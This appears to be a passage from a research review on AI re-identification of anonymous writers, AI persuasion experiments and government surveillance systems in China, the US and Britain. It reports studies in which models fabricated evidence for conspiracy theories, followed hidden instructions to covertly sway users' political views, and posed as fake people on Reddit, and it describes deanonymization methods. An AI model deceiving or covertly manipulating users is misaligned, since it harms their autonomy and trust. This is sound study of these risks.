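Organizations that publish interviews or chat logs usually run software that masks names, places and dates. Masking gives little protection against a model that can search the web, because a job, a project and a rough date often identify someone without a name. Wen and Li tested 143 interviews in which at least one AI setup had identified the interviewee. In 85 percent of them, at least one setup could still do so after masking. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut average accuracy from 75 to 34 percent, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make a transcript less useful to honest researchers.

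Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, got better results by using AI for the defense. Their system, AURA, looks for details that could identify the speaker, rewrites those passages, and picks the version that reveals the least. They tested it on 53 Anthropic interviews whose speakers had been identified in earlier attacks. Three attacking models each identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers after ordinary masking, but at most 7 after AURA. AURA kept roughly three-quarters of the information the researchers wanted to preserve. The attacking models were weaker than the newest models.

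Medical records may be easier to protect. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports that pseudonymizing the text of clinical records is now "very safe" if a hospital combines enough programs for detecting names and other identifying details. One possible reason is that a patient's symptoms rarely appear on the web. Their absence from the web would not protect patients from an insurer or a ministry that has its own record of who received which treatment on which day.

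A person who writes under a pseudonym can ask an AI system to rephrase the text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, rephrasing lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 from about 17 to 10 percent on Reddit comments and from about 41 to 15 percent on peer reviews. Much of the remaining risk comes from what people say, and changing that means losing part of what they wanted to communicate.

Instructions to the model are the weakest protection against whoever controls it. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell to 22 percent. But in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already turned up the name. An operator could read the name in the search log or delete the instruction.

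### Identifying people and judging them

In all of these experiments, the question has a right answer, such as who owns an account, and enough evidence can establish it. Combining clues also narrows the possibilities quickly. If one person in 100 lives in a certain city, one in 1,000 has a certain job and one in 500 keeps bees, and these facts are unrelated, only one person in 50 million fits all three.

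Labels such as "threat" or "terrorist sympathizer" are harder to check than the identity of an account's owner, because people disagree about what the labels mean and there may be no record that could prove a model wrong. A system that is very good at finding an account's owner can therefore be very bad at deciding whether that person deserves attention.

When the people sought are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, as with the 100 organizers among a million people. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are planning violence, and the government's software flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 people correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right, even though the software classifies 99 percent of the population correctly.

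A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave 810 of the planners and about 1,000 innocent people flagged. But another model that reads the same posts will probably flag the same jokes by mistake.

This arithmetic is a serious obstacle for an honest agency. If an officer needs a day to look into each person, the first list would keep about 460 officers busy for a year, and it would still miss 100 of the planners. The agency would also have to explain to judges why it was investigating people who were almost certainly innocent. It could still use the flags as a weak first filter, but only alongside better evidence.

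A ruler who is content to intimidate has less reason to care about punishing innocent people. Suppose the 1,000 people are critics of the government and the penalty is the loss of a travel permit. A critic has a 90 percent chance of losing the permit, compared with 1 percent for someone who stays quiet. The threat therefore deters people from speaking out, even though more than 99 percent of those punished are innocent. Officials also don't have to prove anything to a court that the ruler controls.

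Even this ruler would benefit from some accuracy. If the software flagged half of all innocent people, keeping quiet would offer much less protection, and 5 million people would have a grievance. None of the experiments tested how people respond to threats like these, so this part of the argument is based only on reasoning.

### Attackers with private records

The researchers worked almost entirely with text that was public or that someone had released. A platform's owner or a government official may have much more. The owner can often look up the email address, phone number and internet connection behind an account, without having to infer a name from someone's hobbies. A government may be able to demand the same details, or compare a shortlist of suspects with tax and travel records. Police databases and facial recognition offer other ways to identify people. The experiments may therefore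 exaggerate how easily a stranger could find a careful person and understate what an insider could do.

The closest test of privately held records used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues left out people who had searched for themselves, then chose 40 histories with many references to the same places, jobs or interests. An AI agent with web access identified the people behind 10 of them, and the researchers confirmed each match from public evidence. Because they picked promising cases, the result can't be used to estimate how many AOL users an attacker could identify. Identifying someone also links them to every search in their history, including any about an illness, a debt or a family crisis.

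Even a simple list of suspects helps a model identify an author. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the names of 3,672 people who had reviewed for the 2020 conference and asked it to choose among them. Its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55 to 76 percent. The highest possible score was 84 percent because some reviewers weren't on the list. An agency chief trying to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint would also have a staff list, and years of each employee's emails to compare with it. None of these studies tested an attacker with that much material.

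## Experiments on persuasion and whether personal data strengthens it

Someone who controls a chatbot and knows a lot about its users may want to change their minds rather than expose their secrets. Suppose the owner of a popular assistant wants people to oppose a new tax, and one user has told the assistant about her gambling debts. The assistant could reason with her by giving her facts about the tax that she can check and reject. It could deceive her by inventing figures or presenting its owner's argument as neutral advice. It could also use what it knows to pressure her, by making its appeal on a night when she is frightened about money or by hinting that her husband might hear about the debts.

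In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect. He calls deception manipulation, and adds that people often confuse the two. Researchers have tested both reasons and deception on tens of thousands of volunteers. They have barely tested pressure, probably because no ethics board would let them use volunteers' secrets to frighten them. The experiments therefore reveal little about blackmail, where personal data is most obviously valuable.

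### Does it help to know the person?

Microtargeting means fitting a message to its recipient's personal data. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica made it notorious with claims about its own role in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US presidential election. Language models make microtargeting much cheaper because they can write a different message for every voter, but that does not establish whether those messages work better than a single good one.

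Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in written debates of about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

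When GPT-4 had the six facts, participants' odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who had no personal data. This means that when GPT-4 and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 percent of the time. Without the data, GPT-4 did not clearly beat humans, and having the data did not make humans more persuasive.

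That result mixes the effect of the data with the effect of the debater. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The original paper reported a significant gain in that comparison too, but the finding depended on a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), published in September, puts the gain at 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −3 to +128 percent. With only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and data, the experiment was too small to show whether the six facts helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

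*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. Its two experiments, run in May 2024 with about 3,700 Americans, covered immigration and whether teachers should bring their own views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion. Some people read a generic message, and others read one written to suit their traits and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation with a chatbot that either argued directly or asked questions to draw out their own reasons for changing. The messages and conversations mostly shifted opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, though the researchers might have missed an advantage smaller than about 2 points.

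In December 2025 the journal Science published a study that was large enough to find smaller differences. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, analyzed 76,977 responses from people in Britain, each of whom had talked with one of 19 language models about a political position. (Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, since many took part more than once.) The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put the person's opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labeled with such data, and used a second model that took the data into account when choosing between possible replies. On average, personal data added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5 percent. Other changes did more:

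| What the researchers changed | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Gave the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Used ten times as much computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| Told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
| Used a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

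The best instructions made a model 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, and post-training (further training) increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Choosing among its possible replies also made a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A person who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need to own an AI company or a large store of personal data.

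### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to. The interval in the corrected debate study is wide enough to include both a very large benefit from personal data and almost none. The Science study's estimate is much more precise and falls at the low end of that interval.

The debates may also have favored tailoring. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. A model that can write several paragraphs can include many arguments, one of which will probably appeal to the reader. In a long conversation, people also reveal what they think, so a model that starts without personal data soon has some. But neither explanation fits Argyle's single messages, which allowed no conversation and still gained little from tailoring.

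A more general explanation is that people differ less in what persuades them than campaign consultants assume. Suppose half of all voters respond best to argument A and half to argument B, and the better argument moves each voter *d* points further than the other. A campaign that sends everyone argument A loses *d* points with half the voters, or *d*/2 on average, and perfect tailoring would recover that loss. A gain of 0.43 points would mean that the better argument moved voters less than one point further than the other, so even knowing exactly which voters belong in which half would help a campaign little.

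The kind of personal data also matters. The researchers mostly used demographic facts and political opinions, which a model could often guess from a few replies. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, warned that their failure to find a benefit from demographic tailoring was better read as a lower bound on what models could do. Argyle and colleagues also allow that information that is harder to obtain might work better. Meta's Muse keeps notes on its users' quarrels and on which prompts work on those users, and none of these studies gave a model anything comparable. The experiments are good evidence that knowing someone's age, job and party does little to make an argument about policy more persuasive, but they provide only weak evidence about what someone could do with years of private messages.

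### How persuasive chatbots have become

Even without personal data, chatbots now persuade better than experts do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, by the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. People rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral, ordinary people shifted their partners' opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours. AI systems beat these groups by 4.6 to 8.2 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent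 supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It sent about 294 words almost at once, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. This fits the weak results for microtargeting, because making many claims does not require knowing who is reading.

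In another of these experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser who had worked for the charity's former fundraising firm raised it by about 7 pence. Linch (2026) objects in the Forethought article *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…* that people may treat fractions of a pound very differently from a real donation.

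Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. An owner who wanted lasting influence would need to repeat the message, which is easier through an assistant that people use every day than through a campaign that reaches them once.

An owner also has little reason to disguise the assistant as a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with a language model. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's opinions as fixed, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

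### Persuading people of things that aren't true

If false claims persuade people as well as true ones, an owner who orders a chatbot to lie might do as much harm as an honest owner does good. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o gave similar results, so its safeguards made almost no difference. After the chatbot supplied invented evidence, one participant went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior.

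Participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than the other chatbot's arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one. Those who trusted AI more at the start were easier to persuade in either direction.

GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting the conspiracy theories when the researchers changed its system prompt to require only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theories, while its arguments against them remained about as effective as before. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it still misled some people by picking suggestive true facts and leaving out the context.

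Newer models differed greatly when the researchers gave them permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly disobeyed and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows a developer can build a powerful model that resists such orders from a customer. The result is less reassuring about the developer's own chief executive, who could have the model retrained, and not reassuring at all about someone who runs an open-weight model.

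After a second conversation in which the chatbot refuted its own false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start, and the one who had been 99 percent sure dropped to 10 percent. Talking to a chatbot that promoted a theory also did little to make people willing to post in support of the theory. But the researchers immediately corrected everyone they had misled. A chatbot's owner who was lying on purpose would not do that, and outsiders wouldn't know which users to contact.

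### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would talk about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, created a situation closer to that of an AI assistant's owner, whose users choose their own topics. They built an assistant with web search, voice input and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They asked people who already used another AI to bring a file describing their preferences.

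After four weeks, when participants had got used to the assistant, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the stealth group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each participant's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant could do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once per session. The control and single-conversation groups both used the assistant without these instructions, but at the end each person in the single-conversation group also had one chat with a bot that openly argued against their view. The researchers expected basic income to be an easy topic for persuasion because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into talk about jobs and money.

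Even so, the assistant had trouble bringing up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, although participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

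Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a five-point scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. In a vote among participants on a $1,500 monthly payment, the hidden argument would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to +3.7, so the true effect could be zero.

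Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of seeing a hidden argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument affected only the people who saw it, its effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were short. The median stealth conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

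Timing also favored the open conversation because people answered the questions immediately afterward. Among participants who had an opening for a hidden argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who encountered one was 0.14 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the researchers didn't choose these participants at random, but it suggests that the effect of earlier hidden arguments had partly worn off.

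A hidden instruction can shift opinion more when people are already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the assistant and secretly told it to be positive with half of them. The instruction shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment.

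### What this means for an owner

An owner who quietly adds one political instruction to an AI assistant should expect a small effect, but a small effect can still matter if the assistant has many users. If 20 million voters used it, a shift of 1 percentage point would change 200,000 votes, which could decide a close election. This assumes that the uncertain 1-point estimate is right and also applies to candidates, about whom voters usually have firmer opinions than about basic income.

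To get a larger effect, the owner would have to bring up politics more often or argue harder, and users would be more likely to notice, as they did when Grok began inserting claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations in May 2025. Velez and colleagues point out that auditors could also catch hidden persuasion by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and looking for changes in its answers. Auditors would find this harder if the chatbot used personal data to decide whom to influence, because their test accounts might never get the biased answers.

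The experiment covered one topic for eight weeks and used deliberately mild hidden instructions. The researchers didn't train the model to be persuasive, though the Science study found that such training could matter more than the choice of instructions. They also didn't test an assistant that leaned the same way on dozens of topics for years. They argue that a broad slant would be easier to detect, which seems right for crude bias but less certain for slight bias.

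They also didn't test an owner's power to choose which facts users see. An assistant that picks the day's news can bring up politics before the user does. The researchers could have used their digest to test this, but it carried the same economics story for all three groups, so the results don't show how choosing the news affects opinion. Costello's chatbot misled people with true statements, and a news digest could do the same by leaving things out, with no false sentence for fact-checkers to correct.

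Finally, the experiment didn't measure whether personal data made the assistant more persuasive. The assistant had each person's opinion of basic income, and many participants had brought a file of their preferences, but the researchers didn't compare this assistant with one that lacked the information. The assistant also didn't try to exploit anyone's fears, debts or family troubles.

An owner can also have influence without misleading ordinary users. If rival campaigns all rely on the same few models to write to voters, the companies that control those models can decide which positions campaigns can use them to argue for. In their comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues note that this would give those companies power even if every campaign had equal access.

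### Why real campaigns show so little

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), written two weeks after the US midterm elections, argues that chatbots have not transformed elections, though some have shifted opinion by ten points or more in experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. If the ads had worked, Tadepalli reasons, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. A few campaigns had chatbots text voters, and in one of them only 1.7 percent of those targeted replied.

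The low reply rate is Tadepalli's best evidence. If everyone who replied had been persuaded as much as the people in the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would have gained about a third of a percentage point among the voters it texted. The real gain was probably smaller, because many people who answer a text message don't stay for a long discussion. Linch and Simon also see attention as the main obstacle. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. The saving is useful for a campaign, but not dramatic.

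The argument from the polls is much weaker. AI-generated ads are one-way messages, and in the Science study, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons unrelated to advertising. If AI had won Republicans one extra point, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden it.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can persuade people outside paid experiments. Linch describes a covert test on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their opinions and invite others to challenge them. Researchers in Zurich let GPT-4o argue there under invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counselor. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98 percent of human users. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. Linch thinks the deception made the test more realistic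 in one respect, because manipulators will lie too, so ordinary experiments may understate how persuasive AI can be. But the forum's members, unlike most voters, had already agreed to listen.

Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects and guesses that AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense. Velez and colleagues take a similar view of covert persuasion, but they expect opportunities for it to grow as people use chatbots in more areas of their lives. Politics is a small part of that use for now. They cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

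## Surveillance systems in use and their measured effects

Experiments with volunteers can't show what happens when a government watches people who can't opt out. The best-documented case of such surveillance is in Xinjiang, a region of northwest China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers records on everyone in the region and flags people for officers to investigate.

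### How the Xinjiang platform works

In early 2018 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use to send data to the platform and receive tasks from it. The group had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer the app. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), the group's report, describes the findings. The app prompts officials to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, religious status and car color. The platform adds data from cameras, checkpoints, package deliveries, electricity use and devices that detect nearby phones. It links this information to the person's national ID number.

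Some of the cameras recognize faces, but the step that decides whom to flag looked fairly crude, and much of it seemed to consist of if-then rules. For instance, the platform tells officers to investigate anyone who drives a car registered to another person. It also flags people who use more electricity than normal or leave their home district without permission, and the app treats 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) likewise describes a system that combines advanced computer vision with simple rules for choosing whom to detain.

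Officials can search for anyone by name, ID number or address, but they need a superior's approval to open a full profile. This approval is an internal check, because the police answer only to the Communist Party. When one village party secretary showed off the platform to his superior, he picked a household at random, and a technician immediately pulled up its coordinates and information about the family.

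The platform still needed a lot of human labor. The authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were "tired and reddened" from keeping up with the platform's demands. The app also scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks, at a time when the government was detaining officials it thought disloyal. Forethought worries that AI will replace the people who could refuse an order, but the government in Xinjiang still relied on such people and used much simpler software to monitor them.

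The Chinese government says it aims to fight terrorism, separatism and extremism. Xinjiang has had violent attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi, and in 2019 the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Human Rights Watch objects that much of the behavior the platform flags has no clear connection to terrorism.

Human Rights Watch studied a November 2017 version of the app, but had no password for it and never saw the central system. A leaked list of over 2,000 detainees in Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, gives more direct evidence of the consequences. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020), the platform apparently flagged these people, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps. The list contains only detainees, so it doesn't show how many flagged people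 officials let go.

### Facial recognition and protest across China

Nobody can separate the effect of surveillance in Xinjiang from the effect of mass detention. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect of facial recognition alone across China's prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and identified 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies.

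Local security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. About 18 more incidents (one standard deviation) were followed by about 0.7 more contracts the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Something else, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both. A second analysis therefore used only the unrest that local weather could help predict, because weather can affect whether people protest but gives police no separate reason to buy software. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

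Whether the purchases reduce unrest is harder to measure. Since police buy the technology in places where people protest, a simple comparison could make it look like a cause of protest. The researchers instead asked whether weather that normally favors unrest leads to less of it in prefectures that already have a lot of facial recognition. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = *aW* + *bS* + *cWS* + other factors,

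where *W* is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts and *S* is the stock of facial recognition that local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. If *c* is negative, the weather matters less where the stock is larger. The basic version of the model gave *a* = 0.92 and *c* = −0.23, so one standard deviation more facial recognition cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The researchers ran the same test on other things that might explain the result:

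| What the prefecture had more of (by one standard deviation) | Change in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | −25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with new cameras | −62% |
| New cameras alone | No suppressing effect |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | −5% (not statistically significant) |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −1% (not statistically significant) |

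The pattern makes sense because cameras are of limited use against a crowd if nobody can identify the faces, and hospital software shouldn't affect protests.

This study is the best evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest, but its main estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Facial recognition was not randomly assigned, so the prefectures that bought more of it may also have treated protesters more harshly. Beraja and colleagues checked whether police hiring or local leaders' hopes of promotion could explain the result and found that neither did. Their data on unrest come from news reports in China, which censors the news, although they argue that censors have mostly left local unrest alone and that the study's counts match those of Radio Free Asia. The study also can't show whether people stayed home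 out of fear or because police had already detained the organizers. The researchers do not conclude that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

The study also found that police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the new officers worked at desks. This is rare direct evidence that AI can replace some of the human labor in surveillance.

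These data all predate the wide use of language models. There is much less evidence on how Chinese agencies use such models, and some of it comes from OpenAI, which can see what people in China ask ChatGPT. In 2025 the company reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help with code and sales pitches for a tool to monitor Western social media for talk of protests against China. It also reported banning a user who asked for help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and flag trips by Uyghurs. These requests show what some people wanted to build or sell, but not that any agency runs such a system. OpenAI also can't see what Chinese agencies do with Chinese models.

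### Immigration enforcement in the United States

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has worked since 2014 with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that supplies the system ICE uses to manage investigations. In April 2025 Palantir won a contract worth almost $30 million to build another system, ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. ICE wanted to use it to choose whom to pursue, track people who leave the country on their own and manage deportation logistics.

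ICE officers also carry a Palantir app called ELITE on their phones. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, summarize what the public knows about it. According to internal ICE materials obtained by the news site 404 Media, ELITE draws on government databases, data brokers and the open internet. It shows possible targets for deportation on a map, compiles a file on each person, and scores how likely it is that the person's address is current. (Some of the addresses reportedly come from the federal health department.)

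The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE's output as "normalized address data", meaning addresses put into a standard form, and says officers are not supposed to use it as a principal basis for legally significant decisions. DHS therefore doesn't class the app as "high impact", a label that would bring stricter safeguards. But officers have testified under oath that they also use ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where many people have some connection to immigration. Choosing areas this way brings officers to where those people's neighbors live, though an address score concerns one person and gives officers no reason to suspect the neighbors.

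Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues add that the public record does not show how accurate ELITE is, exactly which data it uses, or how much officers check its output. Five ICE officials in different regions told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that every deportation officer's phone comes with ELITE. Those officers include people who joined in a rushed hiring drive and had not yet passed their background checks. Loftus also reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to him.

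Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, found records indicating that ICE wants to add files from LexisNexis, a large data broker, to these systems. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, describes court records from a lawsuit in Maine brought by people who observe ICE operations. The records show that data ICE holds on the subjects of its cases can reach the officers who screen travelers at the border. So if an ICE officer opens a file on someone for filming an arrest, that person could have trouble at an airport years later. The fact that data can be shared this way doesn't prove that ICE has done so to punish observers.

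ICE also uses a facial recognition phone app, Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph taken in the street with images the government holds and returns a possible identity. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reports a plan to give the tool to thousands of local police officers.

Evidence about mistakes comes mostly from ordinary policing. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology. This is a minimum, because it leaves out people who never learned why the police picked them. Nobody knows how many correct arrests to compare it with. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes one case, in which police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio over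 a bad check. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied on the facial recognition match alone, although department policy allowed officers to treat a match only as a lead. In November a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed.

Agencies also buy location data. Many phone apps record the phone's location, and brokers sell the records with an advertising number in place of a name. An analyst can list the phones that were in a building at a certain hour and trace one to the address where it is kept overnight, which often identifies the owner. In 2023 the inspector general of DHS found that ICE and two other agencies had bought such data without completing the required privacy assessments. ICE said it had stopped, but 404 Media reported in 2025 that it was buying a similar tool again. There is no public count of how many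 people ICE has tracked this way.

Another part of DHS, the Border Patrol, reportedly uses financial data to decide which drivers to stop. *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (Cushing, 2026) quotes a 404 Media investigation into secretive units that analyze Americans' "financial activity and other data". The units pass tips to local police, who pull over drivers who aren't suspected of a specific crime. Cushing believes that the government gives the units bank records in bulk, which is a stronger claim than the passage he quotes makes.

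### License plates

The private company Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles. Its software reads each license plate and records the time and place, so police can look up where a car has been or get an alert when a wanted car passes. Sania and colleagues report that Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 US cities and connect to state databases and the FBI's national crime database. The FBI's records are sometimes out of date, so police can stop the wrong driver even when the software reads the plate correctly.

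In a 2024 study, Flock said its cameras help solve about 10 percent of all reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who had advised on the study later said that the police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. The cameras do help in individual cases, such as finding a stolen car, but those cases don't establish the national figure.

No single official runs the network. Police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations own the data from their own cameras, but many share it, so one search can reach cameras in many towns. Split ownership therefore offers less protection, compared with a central government database, than it appears to. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies get around state limits on the use of plate data. Police have to enter a reason for each search, but investigators have found entries too vague for an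 auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Some officers have used plate readers to follow former partners. Sania and colleagues conclude that Flock cannot detect abuse by its users. When something goes wrong, the company, the police and the camera's owner can blame one another.

### British intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies reveal far less. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London advocacy group Privacy International, says Britain's agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data. It says the tools can "likely" analyze sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets.

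In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said publicly that their agencies use AI to summarize material, generate ideas and find important information in large collections. The British government has allocated an extra £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology, though perhaps only part of that will go to AI. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that the government had hired Amazon to host data for its intelligence agencies.

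But Privacy International acknowledges that it had to rely partly on assumptions based on how other countries use AI and what the tools can do. This method can show which uses are plausible, but not whether British agencies have bought a particular tool or how often analysts use it. The group did not establish which models the agencies run on which data, how many analysts can search the results, how often the AI is wrong, or whether anyone has suffered as a result.

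Britain's intelligence agencies hold "bulk personal datasets", large collections of data mostly about people who are not suspected of anything. The Intercept (2016) covered official documents about these datasets, which according to Privacy International's legal officer could include medical records, financial data and the petitions people have signed. Davies and Defer (2023) reported in *UK spy agencies propose weakening safeguards that limit AI training* that the agencies were lobbying to relax "burdensome" limits on training AI with such data.

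GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made its case for AI in *Pioneering a New National Security* (2021). Its proposed uses included finding images of child abuse, tracing trafficking networks through financial transactions and detecting fake videos, according to *On Her Majesty’s Secret Algorithm*, a newsletter article about the plan. These are serious purposes, and software can search huge collections for known abuse images better than people can. But a tool that maps relationships in a trafficking gang can also map them in a protest group, and outsiders cannot check which the agencies are doing.

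### Do people behave differently?

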